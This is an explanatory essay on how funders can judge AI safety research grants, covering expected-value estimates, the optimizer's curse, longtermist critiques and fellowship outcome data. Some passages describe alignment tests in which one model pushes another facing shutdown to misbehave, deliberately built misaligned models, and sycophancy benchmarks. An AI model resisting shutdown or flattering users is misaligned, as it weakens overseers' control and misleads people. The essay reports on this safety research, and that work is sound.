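In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against waiting, in an essay reprinted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026). He considered the possibility that people will build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. In that case researchers could already study roughly the right kind of system, and building it wouldn't necessarily teach them how to align it. Christiano rejected the idea that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". Today's leading models, neural networks that companies train on a vast scale, are close to what he had in mind, so nearsightedness was probably less of a problem for this research than Ord feared.

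### When the chain stops at the paper

Critics can accept all of this and still object that nobody has to read a paper or act on it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that research could do worse than go unread. Without regulation, cautious AI companies would adopt safety findings and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them and pull ahead. The leading company would then be more reckless than the one that would have led without the research. This argument rests on premises, without data on what companies do. It also assumes that safety measures slow a company down, but Leike reports that fairly simple additions to training almost eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's models, and a rival could copy a fix like that without slowing down much.

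A finding can also mislead the people who use it. Developers may use safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, to choose between AI models. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who relied on the score could therefore choose a model without that ability over one that has it.

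The usual reply is that a funder can plan for the later steps between research and lower risk. It can ask who will use the work, pay for briefings as well as papers, and support rules that make reckless companies adopt what cautious ones have learned. This is a good reply for applied research, but basic research is harder to defend this way because its first users are other researchers, and it may take several more papers to affect a decision that matters. An applicant for basic research should at least be able to say what the next group of researchers would do differently. We can learn only from past cases how often such research eventually lowers a risk.

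### Whether the problem is tractable

Jacobin objected that nobody has a robust technical road map to safe AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, is much more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They call for an aggressive policy response.

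There is evidence of progress on weaker systems. In Anthropic's main test of alignment, one AI model puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A third model judges the result. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's models did much better on this test in November 2025 than in May, and that OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Researchers also create misaligned models to study, much as biologists use fruit flies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, values these models because they let researchers try a fix, measure the result and repeat.

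Leike works for the company whose models he is praising, and he calls the test very imperfect. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs (2026)* similarly argues that alignment is improving, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models.

This evidence answers part of the objection. Funders call a problem tractable if money can speed up progress on it, even when no one is close to knowing how to solve it completely. But the progress so far is on current models, and most of the catastrophic risk comes from future ones. If Bensinger and colleagues are right, a donor should move money from technical research to policy and advocacy, but their view gives no reason to ignore the risk. A donor who can't tell who is right has some reason to fund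 both, and to pay for experiments that test whether today's methods keep working as models improve.

### Research that makes AI more capable

The third objection is that safety research may increase the danger. A model that follows instructions better is safer in some ways, but it is also a better product, which brings in money for building stronger models. Jacobin makes the same complaint about research on models' written reasoning. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* argues that some alignment techniques could also make it easier for malicious people to use AI for catastrophic purposes, because the model would do what they want.

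In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far progress on safety can be distinguished from progress in general capabilities. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 79 percent. More capable models tended to get worse safety scores on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

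A high correlation means that a company can raise its safety score by training a bigger model. A grantee who reports a higher score therefore hasn't yet shown progress on safety, though the correlation doesn't prove that safety research speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to present capabilities work as safety work in grant applications, and they want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability.

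That correlation can be misleading when it comes from only a few models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and how often a model recognized safe records on R-Judge across nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. On the same twenty, a measure that also counted how well models caught unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. A funder should therefore ask which models and which measure a figure is based on.

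Defenders of this research say that others would soon have made the same advances anyway, and that the benefits outweigh the side effects. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes the second argument for work that deliberately improves AI's ability to do alignment research. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that advancing capabilities is more harmful than it looks, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify doing so. Neither side has measured the net effect, which would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without the research.

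A funder can avoid some of the risk that safety research will advance AI capabilities or help bad actors. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* reviewed published safety papers and found that the most advanced models made the research easier but were rarely necessary for its central method. Theory depended on them least, interpretability somewhat more, and evaluations and benchmarks more still. Much safety research could therefore continue if capabilities stopped advancing, which weakens the case for advancing them for the sake of safety. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of how bad actors could use the method. Funders could ask applicants for the same assessment, along with an estimate of how much the work would help ordinary AI development.

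### If time is short

Ord's 2014 argument assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts. His forecast in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, is much shorter. He gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He is very uncertain, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

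The case for building up the field first is weaker when there is less time. A field that grows by 20 percent a year is about nine times as large after twelve years but only 1.7 times as large after three, and a new degree has fewer years in which to be useful. It is also easier to see which research will help, because researchers can now experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones or may even be their direct predecessors. Both changes favour direct work. Research that has to happen in many stages becomes more urgent, because it will finish too late unless it starts now.

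Ord thinks slow projects, including PhDs, foundational research and new fields, can still be worthwhile, and that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue them. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps roughly 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival.

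Someone with a shorter forecast would do better to fund people who already have the skills. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median is 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. On that forecast, a student who starts a doctorate now will more likely than not finish too late. AI may also do some of the research itself. Leike reports that by the end of 2025 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and he hopes to hand over much more. One commenter on his essay objected that closely related models would tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them. If the commenter is right, training people remains useful even when AI can do most of the research.

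Short deadlines also affect whether a study is worth doing. In the example of the two defences, suppose the disease could arrive while the agency waits for the results. If the delay reduces the defence's value by more than about 29 percent, the study isn't worth doing however valuable the defence is, because a 70 percent chance of the remaining value is worth less than a 50 percent chance of the full value. The agency should guess now, or buy both defences if it can afford to.

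## Estimating a research grant's value in advance

Once a funder has written down the steps by which a grant could lower a risk, it can give each step a probability and multiply them. The result is the grant's expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a student asks for $150,000 to do a doctorate on AI safety. The values below are illustrative and don't come from any study, and another funder could reasonably choose very different ones.

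| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| The student stays in the field | 0.5 |
| A student who stays produces a useful finding | 0.1 |
| A company or government adopts the finding | 0.1 |
| This would not have happened without the grant | 0.3 |
| Cut in the probability of catastrophe once somebody adopts the finding | 0.0001 |

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00000015, or 1.5 in 10 million

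If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive, the grant saves 120 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. It will almost certainly save nobody, but the average is 120 because it has a tiny chance of saving hundreds of millions.

The answer is also extremely sensitive to the five factors. Dividing each by three raises the cost to about $304,000 per life, and none of these changes would look unreasonable on its own. The first factor can't go above 1, but doubling it and tripling the other four lowers the cost to about $8 per life.

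Those extremes require all five guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and five guesses that are each typically off by a factor of three give a product that is typically off by a factor of about twelve. But a funder who is too optimistic about a whole field will probably be too optimistic about every step.

A funder who can't decide between the $1,250 and $304,000 versions should average the lives saved, not the costs per life. At even odds, the grant saves about 60 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,500. Averaging the two costs would instead give about $152,500 per life. Nearly all of the 60 lives come from the optimistic version, so the funder most needs to justify giving that version a 50% chance of being right.

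Each probability also has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. A strong applicant has an 80 percent chance of staying in the field and, if they stay, an 18 percent chance of a useful finding. For a weak applicant, the chances are 20 percent and 2 percent. The overall chance that an applicant stays and finds something useful is then 7.4 percent. Multiplying the averages in the table, 50 and 10 percent, gives only 5 percent because it ignores the fact that most of the people who stay are strong.

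### The last factor

Records of past students can help estimate the first factor, but any estimate of the last is much harder to defend. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that promises to keep the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay its models by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which Gan writes that nobody has measured. Gan therefore fitted the number to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the company can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted value. The plan would therefore fail if the fitted value were twice the true one, which would be a small error for an unmeasured quantity.

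A funder can avoid part of the problem by starting with the target cost per life and calculating how much the finding would need to reduce the risk. The first four factors in the table multiply to 0.0015. For the grant to match the roughly $5,000 per life of well-studied health programmes, the finding would have to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 40,000. An expert may be able to judge whether a particular finding could reduce the probability by that much, even if they can't say exactly how large the reduction would be.

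Scaling the estimate up is another way to check it. At the table's values, $20 billion of identical grants would cut the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, assuming later grants were as good as earlier ones. Anyone who puts the whole risk at 2 percent would have to believe that $20 billion of doctorates could eliminate it. If that seems too cheap, at least one input is too high.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

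Multiplying steps works best when an applicant can name the finding and the people who might use it. For a problem such as alignment, a funder may not know whether a solution would cost $10 million or $100 billion. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offers a way to value research when the cost of a solution is this uncertain.

The method rests on a simple picture of research. A problem has a fixed difficulty, measured in total spending. Researchers solve it when spending reaches that level and get nothing before then. Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems where people don't even know the order of magnitude, which he defines roughly as having no tenfold range of costs that contains more than 30 percent of the probability. For these he suggests treating every order of magnitude between some lowest cost *x* and some highest cost *y* as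 equally likely. The chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *z* is then

log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*).

If the range runs from $10 million to $100 billion, each of its four orders of magnitude has a 25 percent chance. The range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of total spending covers about 7.5 percent of the probability, whether it is from $10 million to $20 million or from $50 billion to $100 billion.

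This gives a precise reason to prefer neglected problems. Failure so far rules out the cheapest solutions, which slightly raises the chance that further money will succeed. Allowing for that, an extra $1 million has about a 0.14 percent chance of solving a problem on which the world has already spent $100 million, and about a 0.004 percent chance if the world has spent $10 billion. The same money is about 33 times as useful on the more neglected problem.

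To turn these chances into a value, Cotton-Barratt assumes that most problems would get solved eventually and that extra money brings the solution forward. The simplest version of his formula is

benefit per extra dollar = *pB* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)),

where *B* is the yearly benefit of having a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. The three parts of the formula correspond to the funders' test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. His example is nuclear fusion. He guessed that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, that the world was spending $5 billion a year, and that there was a 50 percent chance of success before total spending had grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar would then produce about $22 of benefit.

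Difficulty is the hardest input to guess, but the formula uses its logarithm, so a large error in difficulty causes a much smaller error in the estimated benefit. If fusion needed total spending to grow ten-thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, the benefit would fall only by half, to about $11.

The formula gives a second estimate for the doctoral grant. Suppose that solving alignment would remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, which is 800,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that yearly spending is $2 billion, close to what the funders listed earlier expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and that the other guesses are the same as for fusion. The result is about $23,000 per life, some eighteen times the estimate from the chain of steps. If AI companies spend another $2 billion on the same problem, the cost doubles to $46,000. Davis's complaint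 that AI safety is no longer neglected therefore matters a good deal here, because neglectedness directly affects *R*.

For catastrophic risks, the formula's weakest assumption is that a solution keeps its value whenever it arrives. Fusion power would still be useful if it came ten years late, but a method for aligning dangerous AI systems is worth little once those systems have escaped control. For problems like this, the funder needs to estimate the chance of success before a deadline. Cotton-Barratt notes other cases where it would be wrong to assume equal odds for each order of magnitude. Researchers may know a slow method that is certain to work at a high cost, or every solution may include a large and predictable expense. Some problems are impossible, which the formula can account for only through a low value of *p*. He thought his assumptions would usually put the estimate off by no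 more than a factor of two or three, and he presented the method as a starting point.

### Hits-based giving

Either method can lead a funder to choose a grant that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then ran Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy why a funder might accept this. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he regarded them as equally promising.

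Karnofsky expected the best opportunities to look more like the second grant. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or satisfy voters, so they can support ideas that governments and companies find too early or too strange. Ideas with strong evidence are also more likely to have funding already. He thought past grants supported this view. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

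Nobody writes histories of the grants that failed, so such examples may make risky giving look better than it is. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that he hadn't picked his examples from a huge number of candidates, since these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields. This partly answers the objection, but a funder still doesn't know how many failures to expect for each success, and the whole case depends on that number. If the risky grant in his example had a 1 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent, the cost of preventing a death would rise from $2,000 to $20,000.

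The essay also lists rules that suit most decisions but that Karnofsky rejected for this kind of giving. He didn't require strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of experts. He also didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because requiring that would favour ideas that are easy to explain. He accepted that outsiders would often think his staff overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk the outsiders would be right. His safeguards were to study each subject deeply, look for the best counterarguments and be open about doubts.

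The organization has since become somewhat more cautious. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, staff suspect that their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, so for practical reasons they favour safer grants even when a riskier one looks better in theory. They also won't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. The hits they list include David Baker's laboratory, which they began funding in 2017 to apply AI to protein design. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The disappointments include research on fighting malaria with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. This research has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

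Venture capitalists invest in the same way, but they find out which companies succeeded. The doctoral grant has a 0.15 percent chance of getting a finding adopted that would otherwise have gone unused. A funder would need about 667 such grants, costing $100 million, to expect one success. A large foundation could afford this and could check the result. But each adopted finding has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the funder would need about $1 trillion of grants to expect to prevent one. No real portfolio is that large, so a funder can learn from experience about the steps up to adoption but has to rely on judgment about whether an adopted finding will prevent a catastrophe.

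### Why a high estimate should shrink

Critics who call these grants speculative can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to act on the result. Rough estimates contain errors, and a funder who picks the grants with the highest estimates will tend to pick those that were most overestimated, a problem decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. According to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the best-looking of three options falls short of its estimate by an average of about 85 percent of the estimates' standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter). With thirty options, the average shortfall is about twice the standard deviation. If thirty applications are equally good and each estimate is typically out by a factor of twelve, as in the doctoral example, the best-looking one will typically seem over a hundred times better than it is.

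Karnofsky had raised a similar objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits. It begins with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate built this intuition into its scores by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70.

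The ten imaginary reviews serve as a prior, the statisticians' term for what someone believes before seeing new evidence. Bayes's rule shows how to combine the prior with the new evidence, which here is the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation, so a vague estimate gets little weight.

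Charities differ by large multiples, so it makes sense to apply the rule to a scale on which each step up means ten times as much good per dollar (a log10 scale). Let the typical grant be at 0 and the standard deviation of the prior be 0.5, so that about 95 percent of grants are within a factor of ten of the typical one. A new application comes with an estimate of 3, or 1,000 times the typical grant. The error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, which means that it could easily be out by a factor of 30 and occasionally by 1,000. The adjusted figure is

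(0 ÷ 0.5² + 3 ÷ 1.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.5² + 1 ÷ 1.5²) = 0.3,

and 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2. The claimed thousandfold advantage shrinks to about twofold. A funder who had knocked 90 percent off the estimate to be safe would still have believed in a hundredfold advantage.

The twofold figure is the median estimate. A few very good outcomes raise the mean to about 3.6 times the typical grant, and a funder who wants to maximize expected value should use the mean. With either figure, most of the grant's apparent advantage disappears.

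The result depends heavily on the two standard deviations. This table shows what remains of a claimed thousandfold advantage, again using the middle of the range.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Prior standard deviation 0.5 | Prior standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 251 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 8 times |

Moving down a column shows why it can be worth paying for better evidence before making a grant. A second, independent estimate also helps. Two independent estimates of 1,000, each with an error of 1.5, would leave an advantage of about 3.5 times, compared with 2 times for one estimate. The chain of steps and Cotton-Barratt's formula could serve as the two methods, but only if they don't rely on the same guesses.

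Somebody has to choose the prior for the adjustment, and moving across a row shows that the choice can change the answer by a factor of eight. The prior for a doctoral grant in AI safety could come from all charitable grants, all doctorates or all attempts to prevent disasters, and nobody has good figures for how much good any of these groups does. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) disputes Muehlhauser's view that the Bayesian solution is "rather straightforward". Karnofsky also didn't think a formula would usually work. He preferred to state his intuition openly, look for several unrelated lines of evidence and favour charities whose results were well documented.

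Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates and that his own organization, Giving What We Can, already did so informally. He objected that Karnofsky had treated two questions as one, namely whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. A correctly adjusted estimate is still an expected value, so the adjustment is not an argument against speculative research as such. But it does mean that anyone who claims a grant is hundreds of times better than the alternatives needs strong evidence. Karnofsky goes further in another GiveWell essay, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, arguing that an estimate based on weaker evidence should still get less weight even after someone has tried to make the adjustment.

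### Thorstad's three mistakes

The other large number in these calculations is how many people a catastrophe would harm. Longtermists often include everyone who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or 10 million billion lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the benefits.

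His first complaint is that they don't make clear how safe humanity would have to be. Those future people will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of that, the risk of extinction must be about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. Bostrom's reduction in risk looks tiny but is therefore huge, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that today's donors can hardly influence.

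Thorstad also objects to studying one danger as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cut biological risk by 1 percent. In their most favourable case, where that risk was 2 percent per century, the programme saved a year of life for about 13 cents. When Thorstad added other dangers, for a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost per year of life rose to $50, because many of the people saved in the original calculation would have lost their futures to something else. When he counted only a reduction in this century's risk, the cost rose to $250. Oddly, other things being equal, reducing any one danger is less valuable in a more dangerous world.

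The last mistake is to assume that the population won't shrink. Bostrom's figure assumes that it stays at a billion, and other longtermists assume that it stays at 10 billion or grows as humans settle other planets. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility worldwide settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, a few times the number alive today.

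*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that Thorstad's argument raises important issues but fails. The usual counterargument is that nobody knows whether the risk will stay high. With a constant 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the risk soon falls to 0.001 percent and stays there, the expected future lengthens to about 1,000 centuries, almost all of it from that unlikely possibility. Thorstad accepts that the longtermist case would hold if the risk fell and stayed low, but doubts that this will happen.

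This dispute has little effect on the estimate for the doctoral grant, which counts only people alive today. If they face a 20 percent risk per century from other catastrophes, someone with forty years left to live has about a 9 percent chance of dying in one, which only slightly reduces the value of saving that person. Thorstad's point about time still applies, so a funder who claims to have cut a probability by 0.0001 should say over what period.

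His paper gives another reason to be careful when multiplying. The number of future lives depends partly on the number of future catastrophes, because a future with many catastrophes will have fewer people in it. Multiplying separate estimates of the two can therefore give the wrong average, as it did for the strong and weak students.

### Tiny chances and vast stakes

Suppose the estimate for the doctoral grant did include Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives. The grant's 1.5 in 10 million chance would be worth 1.5 billion lives. If the true chance were a million times smaller, the grant would still save 1,500 lives in expectation, at $100 each. Almost any application that mentioned extinction would pass this test, so the calculation would no longer help a funder reject bad ones.

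Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. In a 2011 essay, Karnofsky proposed avoiding this problem by assuming that a claim's possible error grows in proportion to its size, and applying the bell-curve adjustment on an ordinary scale. More extravagant claims then deserve less attention. If the standard deviation of the prior is 1, a claimed benefit of 10 is worth about 0.1 after adjustment, and one of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

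This works because a bell curve treats enormous benefits as almost impossible. Ord objected that it was the wrong curve for such cases. Very large effects do sometimes happen, and a prior that allows for them won't always make extravagant claims worthless. We can't settle how much weight such claims deserve by mathematics alone, since the answer depends on the curve chosen at the start.

A funder could instead ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. The doctoral grant would fail that test, but seven identical grants together would pass it, so the decision would depend on how the funder divides its spending. A programme of 10,000 such grants would have a 0.15 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, which few people would call negligible. It is more sensible to ask first whether the programme as a whole could plausibly make a difference, and then whether each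 grant contributes its share. A mugger's threat would not pass the first of these tests, even if the stranger repeated it many times.

### Counting only people alive today

The strongest reply to the worry about vast stakes is to leave those stakes out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, even for a government that gives future generations no weight.

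They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade if the risk stays constant. They propose a package of measures for the United States that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

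Anyone in a world of fewer than 9 billion people has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans. US government agencies routinely put a dollar value on saving a life, based partly on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the package costs. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, and less cautious assumptions elsewhere, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

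Their best evidence concerns a smaller disaster, COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The world has had roughly one pandemic that bad in a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 percent. Cutting that chance to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the package's pandemic measures would cost. We can make this estimate without forecasting an unprecedented event, though we still have to judge whether the measures would work that well.

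No such record exists for the package as a whole, and the 0.1-point cut in risk is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours. They say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by at least 0.062 points to break even. A critic who thinks governments would waste most of the money can reject the conclusion without making a philosophical mistake.

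Their argument also supports protective measures much more strongly than it supports doctorates and white papers. About 94 percent of the costs they itemize are for biosecurity, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to look for new diseases in wastewater. They allow up to $10 billion, about 3 percent, for AI safety and governance. The package could be an excellent purchase even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

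A government may also accept a price that a donor should refuse. If we count people in every country, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the cut is 0.5 points. Both figures are low for an agency that values a life at $7 million, but they are several times what a donor would pay to save a life through the best health programmes. Some measures in the package must be better value than the average, and a donor would have to find them.

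Shulman and Thornley's figures also provide a check on the estimate for the doctoral grant. At the values in the first table, $1 billion of doctorates would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley budget $400 billion for the same reduction. The catastrophe they consider is larger and their estimate is deliberately cautious, but their preferred figure still leaves an eightyfold gap. A funder who believed the $1,250 estimate would have to explain why paying for doctorates is so much cheaper than almost everything else a government could do.

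## Judging grants for PhDs, fellowships and career changes

The $1,250 estimate for a doctorate is based on the assumptions that half of the students would stay in the field and that 30 percent of the adopted findings would not have happened without the grant. Fellowship programmes publish plenty of figures on how many people stay. The best evidence on what would have happened without a grant comes from medical research.

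### What each grant buys

A doctoral grant supports a student for several years. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover tuition and fees for five years, plus $40,000 a year for living costs and a total of $10,000 for travel, computing and other research costs, which adds up to $210,000 before tuition and fees. The student also needs a university place and a supervisor, so a university assesses the applicant independently.

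Some funders pay for only part of a doctorate. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report includes a grant of up to $40,000 to a student whose university paid too little to cover a new laptop. The Center on Long-Term Risk paid £18,000 for the final year of a PhD on animals and digital minds.

A short fellowship mainly gives the fellow time with an experienced researcher. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood and elsewhere. Fellows received $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 in all, plus housing, meals and travel. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. According to MATS, a language model screened out the weakest and scored the rest, about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and roughly 120 received offers.

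A career-change grant replaces a salary while someone learns a new field. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment. Shimi had just finished a PhD on distributed computing and was already working with Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hubinger was also one of the fund's managers and did not vote on the grant.

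| | Doctorate | Short fellowship | Career change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Future of Life Institute | MATS, autumn 2026 | Grant to Shimi |
| Length | 5 years | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Cost | $210,000 plus tuition and fees | About $30,000 plus housing, meals, travel and staff | $60,000 |
| Supervision | University supervisor | Assigned mentor | Informal collaborator |
| Who selects | The funder and a university | Programme staff, then mentors | Fund managers |

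### What followed a Cambridge grant

In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund also promised Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a three-year PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. Ngo planned to study how much the development of AI resembles the evolution of human intelligence. Many beliefs about future AI rest on that analogy, and the fund expected clarifying it to greatly benefit safety research.

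Asya Bergal, who wrote the fund's case for the grant, gave an unusually clear account of what would have happened without it. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind, where he would have kept doing mainly engineering. He had applied to Cambridge too late for the usual university funding, so without the grant he would have had to wait a year for another chance at that funding. He was also applying for money elsewhere and agreed to return part of the grant if he received any.

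He didn't stay in the PhD for three years. *I'm interviewing prolific AI safety researcher Richard Ngo* places the PhD before his time at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* dates that move to 2021. He worked there on AI governance and co-wrote a well-known paper, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective". By March 2022 he had also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to the field (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). He resigned from OpenAI in November 2024, partly because he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He is now an independent researcher and, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, studies how groups of agents combine into larger ones.

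If the fund wanted a finished thesis, the grant failed. The fund may instead have wanted to keep a talented person in the field. He is still there, but he had worked on AI safety since 2018 and had already written the report that most impressed Bergal. Most plausibly, the grant let him leave engineering about a year early. If he designed the course while the fund was supporting him, that may have been the most useful result, though the fund's report doesn't mention a course. The fund's report also gives only the maximum award, so the final cost may have been much lower than $150,000.

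Ngo is easy to trace because he became prominent, but a student who left to work at a bank would be much harder to find. Since 2021, the fund's grantees have also been able to decline a public report, as Bergal and colleagues announced.

### Where the fellows go

Follow-up data cover many more people, but none of the figures below come with a comparison group.

| Data | People covered | In AI safety | Working on AI capabilities, or at AI companies outside safety teams |
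|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 scholars, within five months | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Not reported |
| MATS announcement, 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | Not reported |
| Profiles from nine fellowships | 647 people | About 80% | About 4.5% |
| Future of Life Institute | 17 listed technical PhD fellows | Not reported | Not reported |

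The 2024 MATS survey had a response rate of 46 percent. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the true share was 36 percent, and if all of them were, it was 90 percent. The 78 percent of respondents working on alignment includes 29 percent who were doing research independently, so only 49 percent had a job or internship in the field. A correction to the survey report lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, including two who worked on training Anthropic's models. Two of the three answered too late to be included in the statistics.

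Results also depend on when someone asks. MATS reported that 17 percent of the scholars who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension had not found employment by December. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it said that about 80 percent of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows so far. A later MATS announcement applied the figure only to people who finished before 2025, which is more informative because they have had time to find work.

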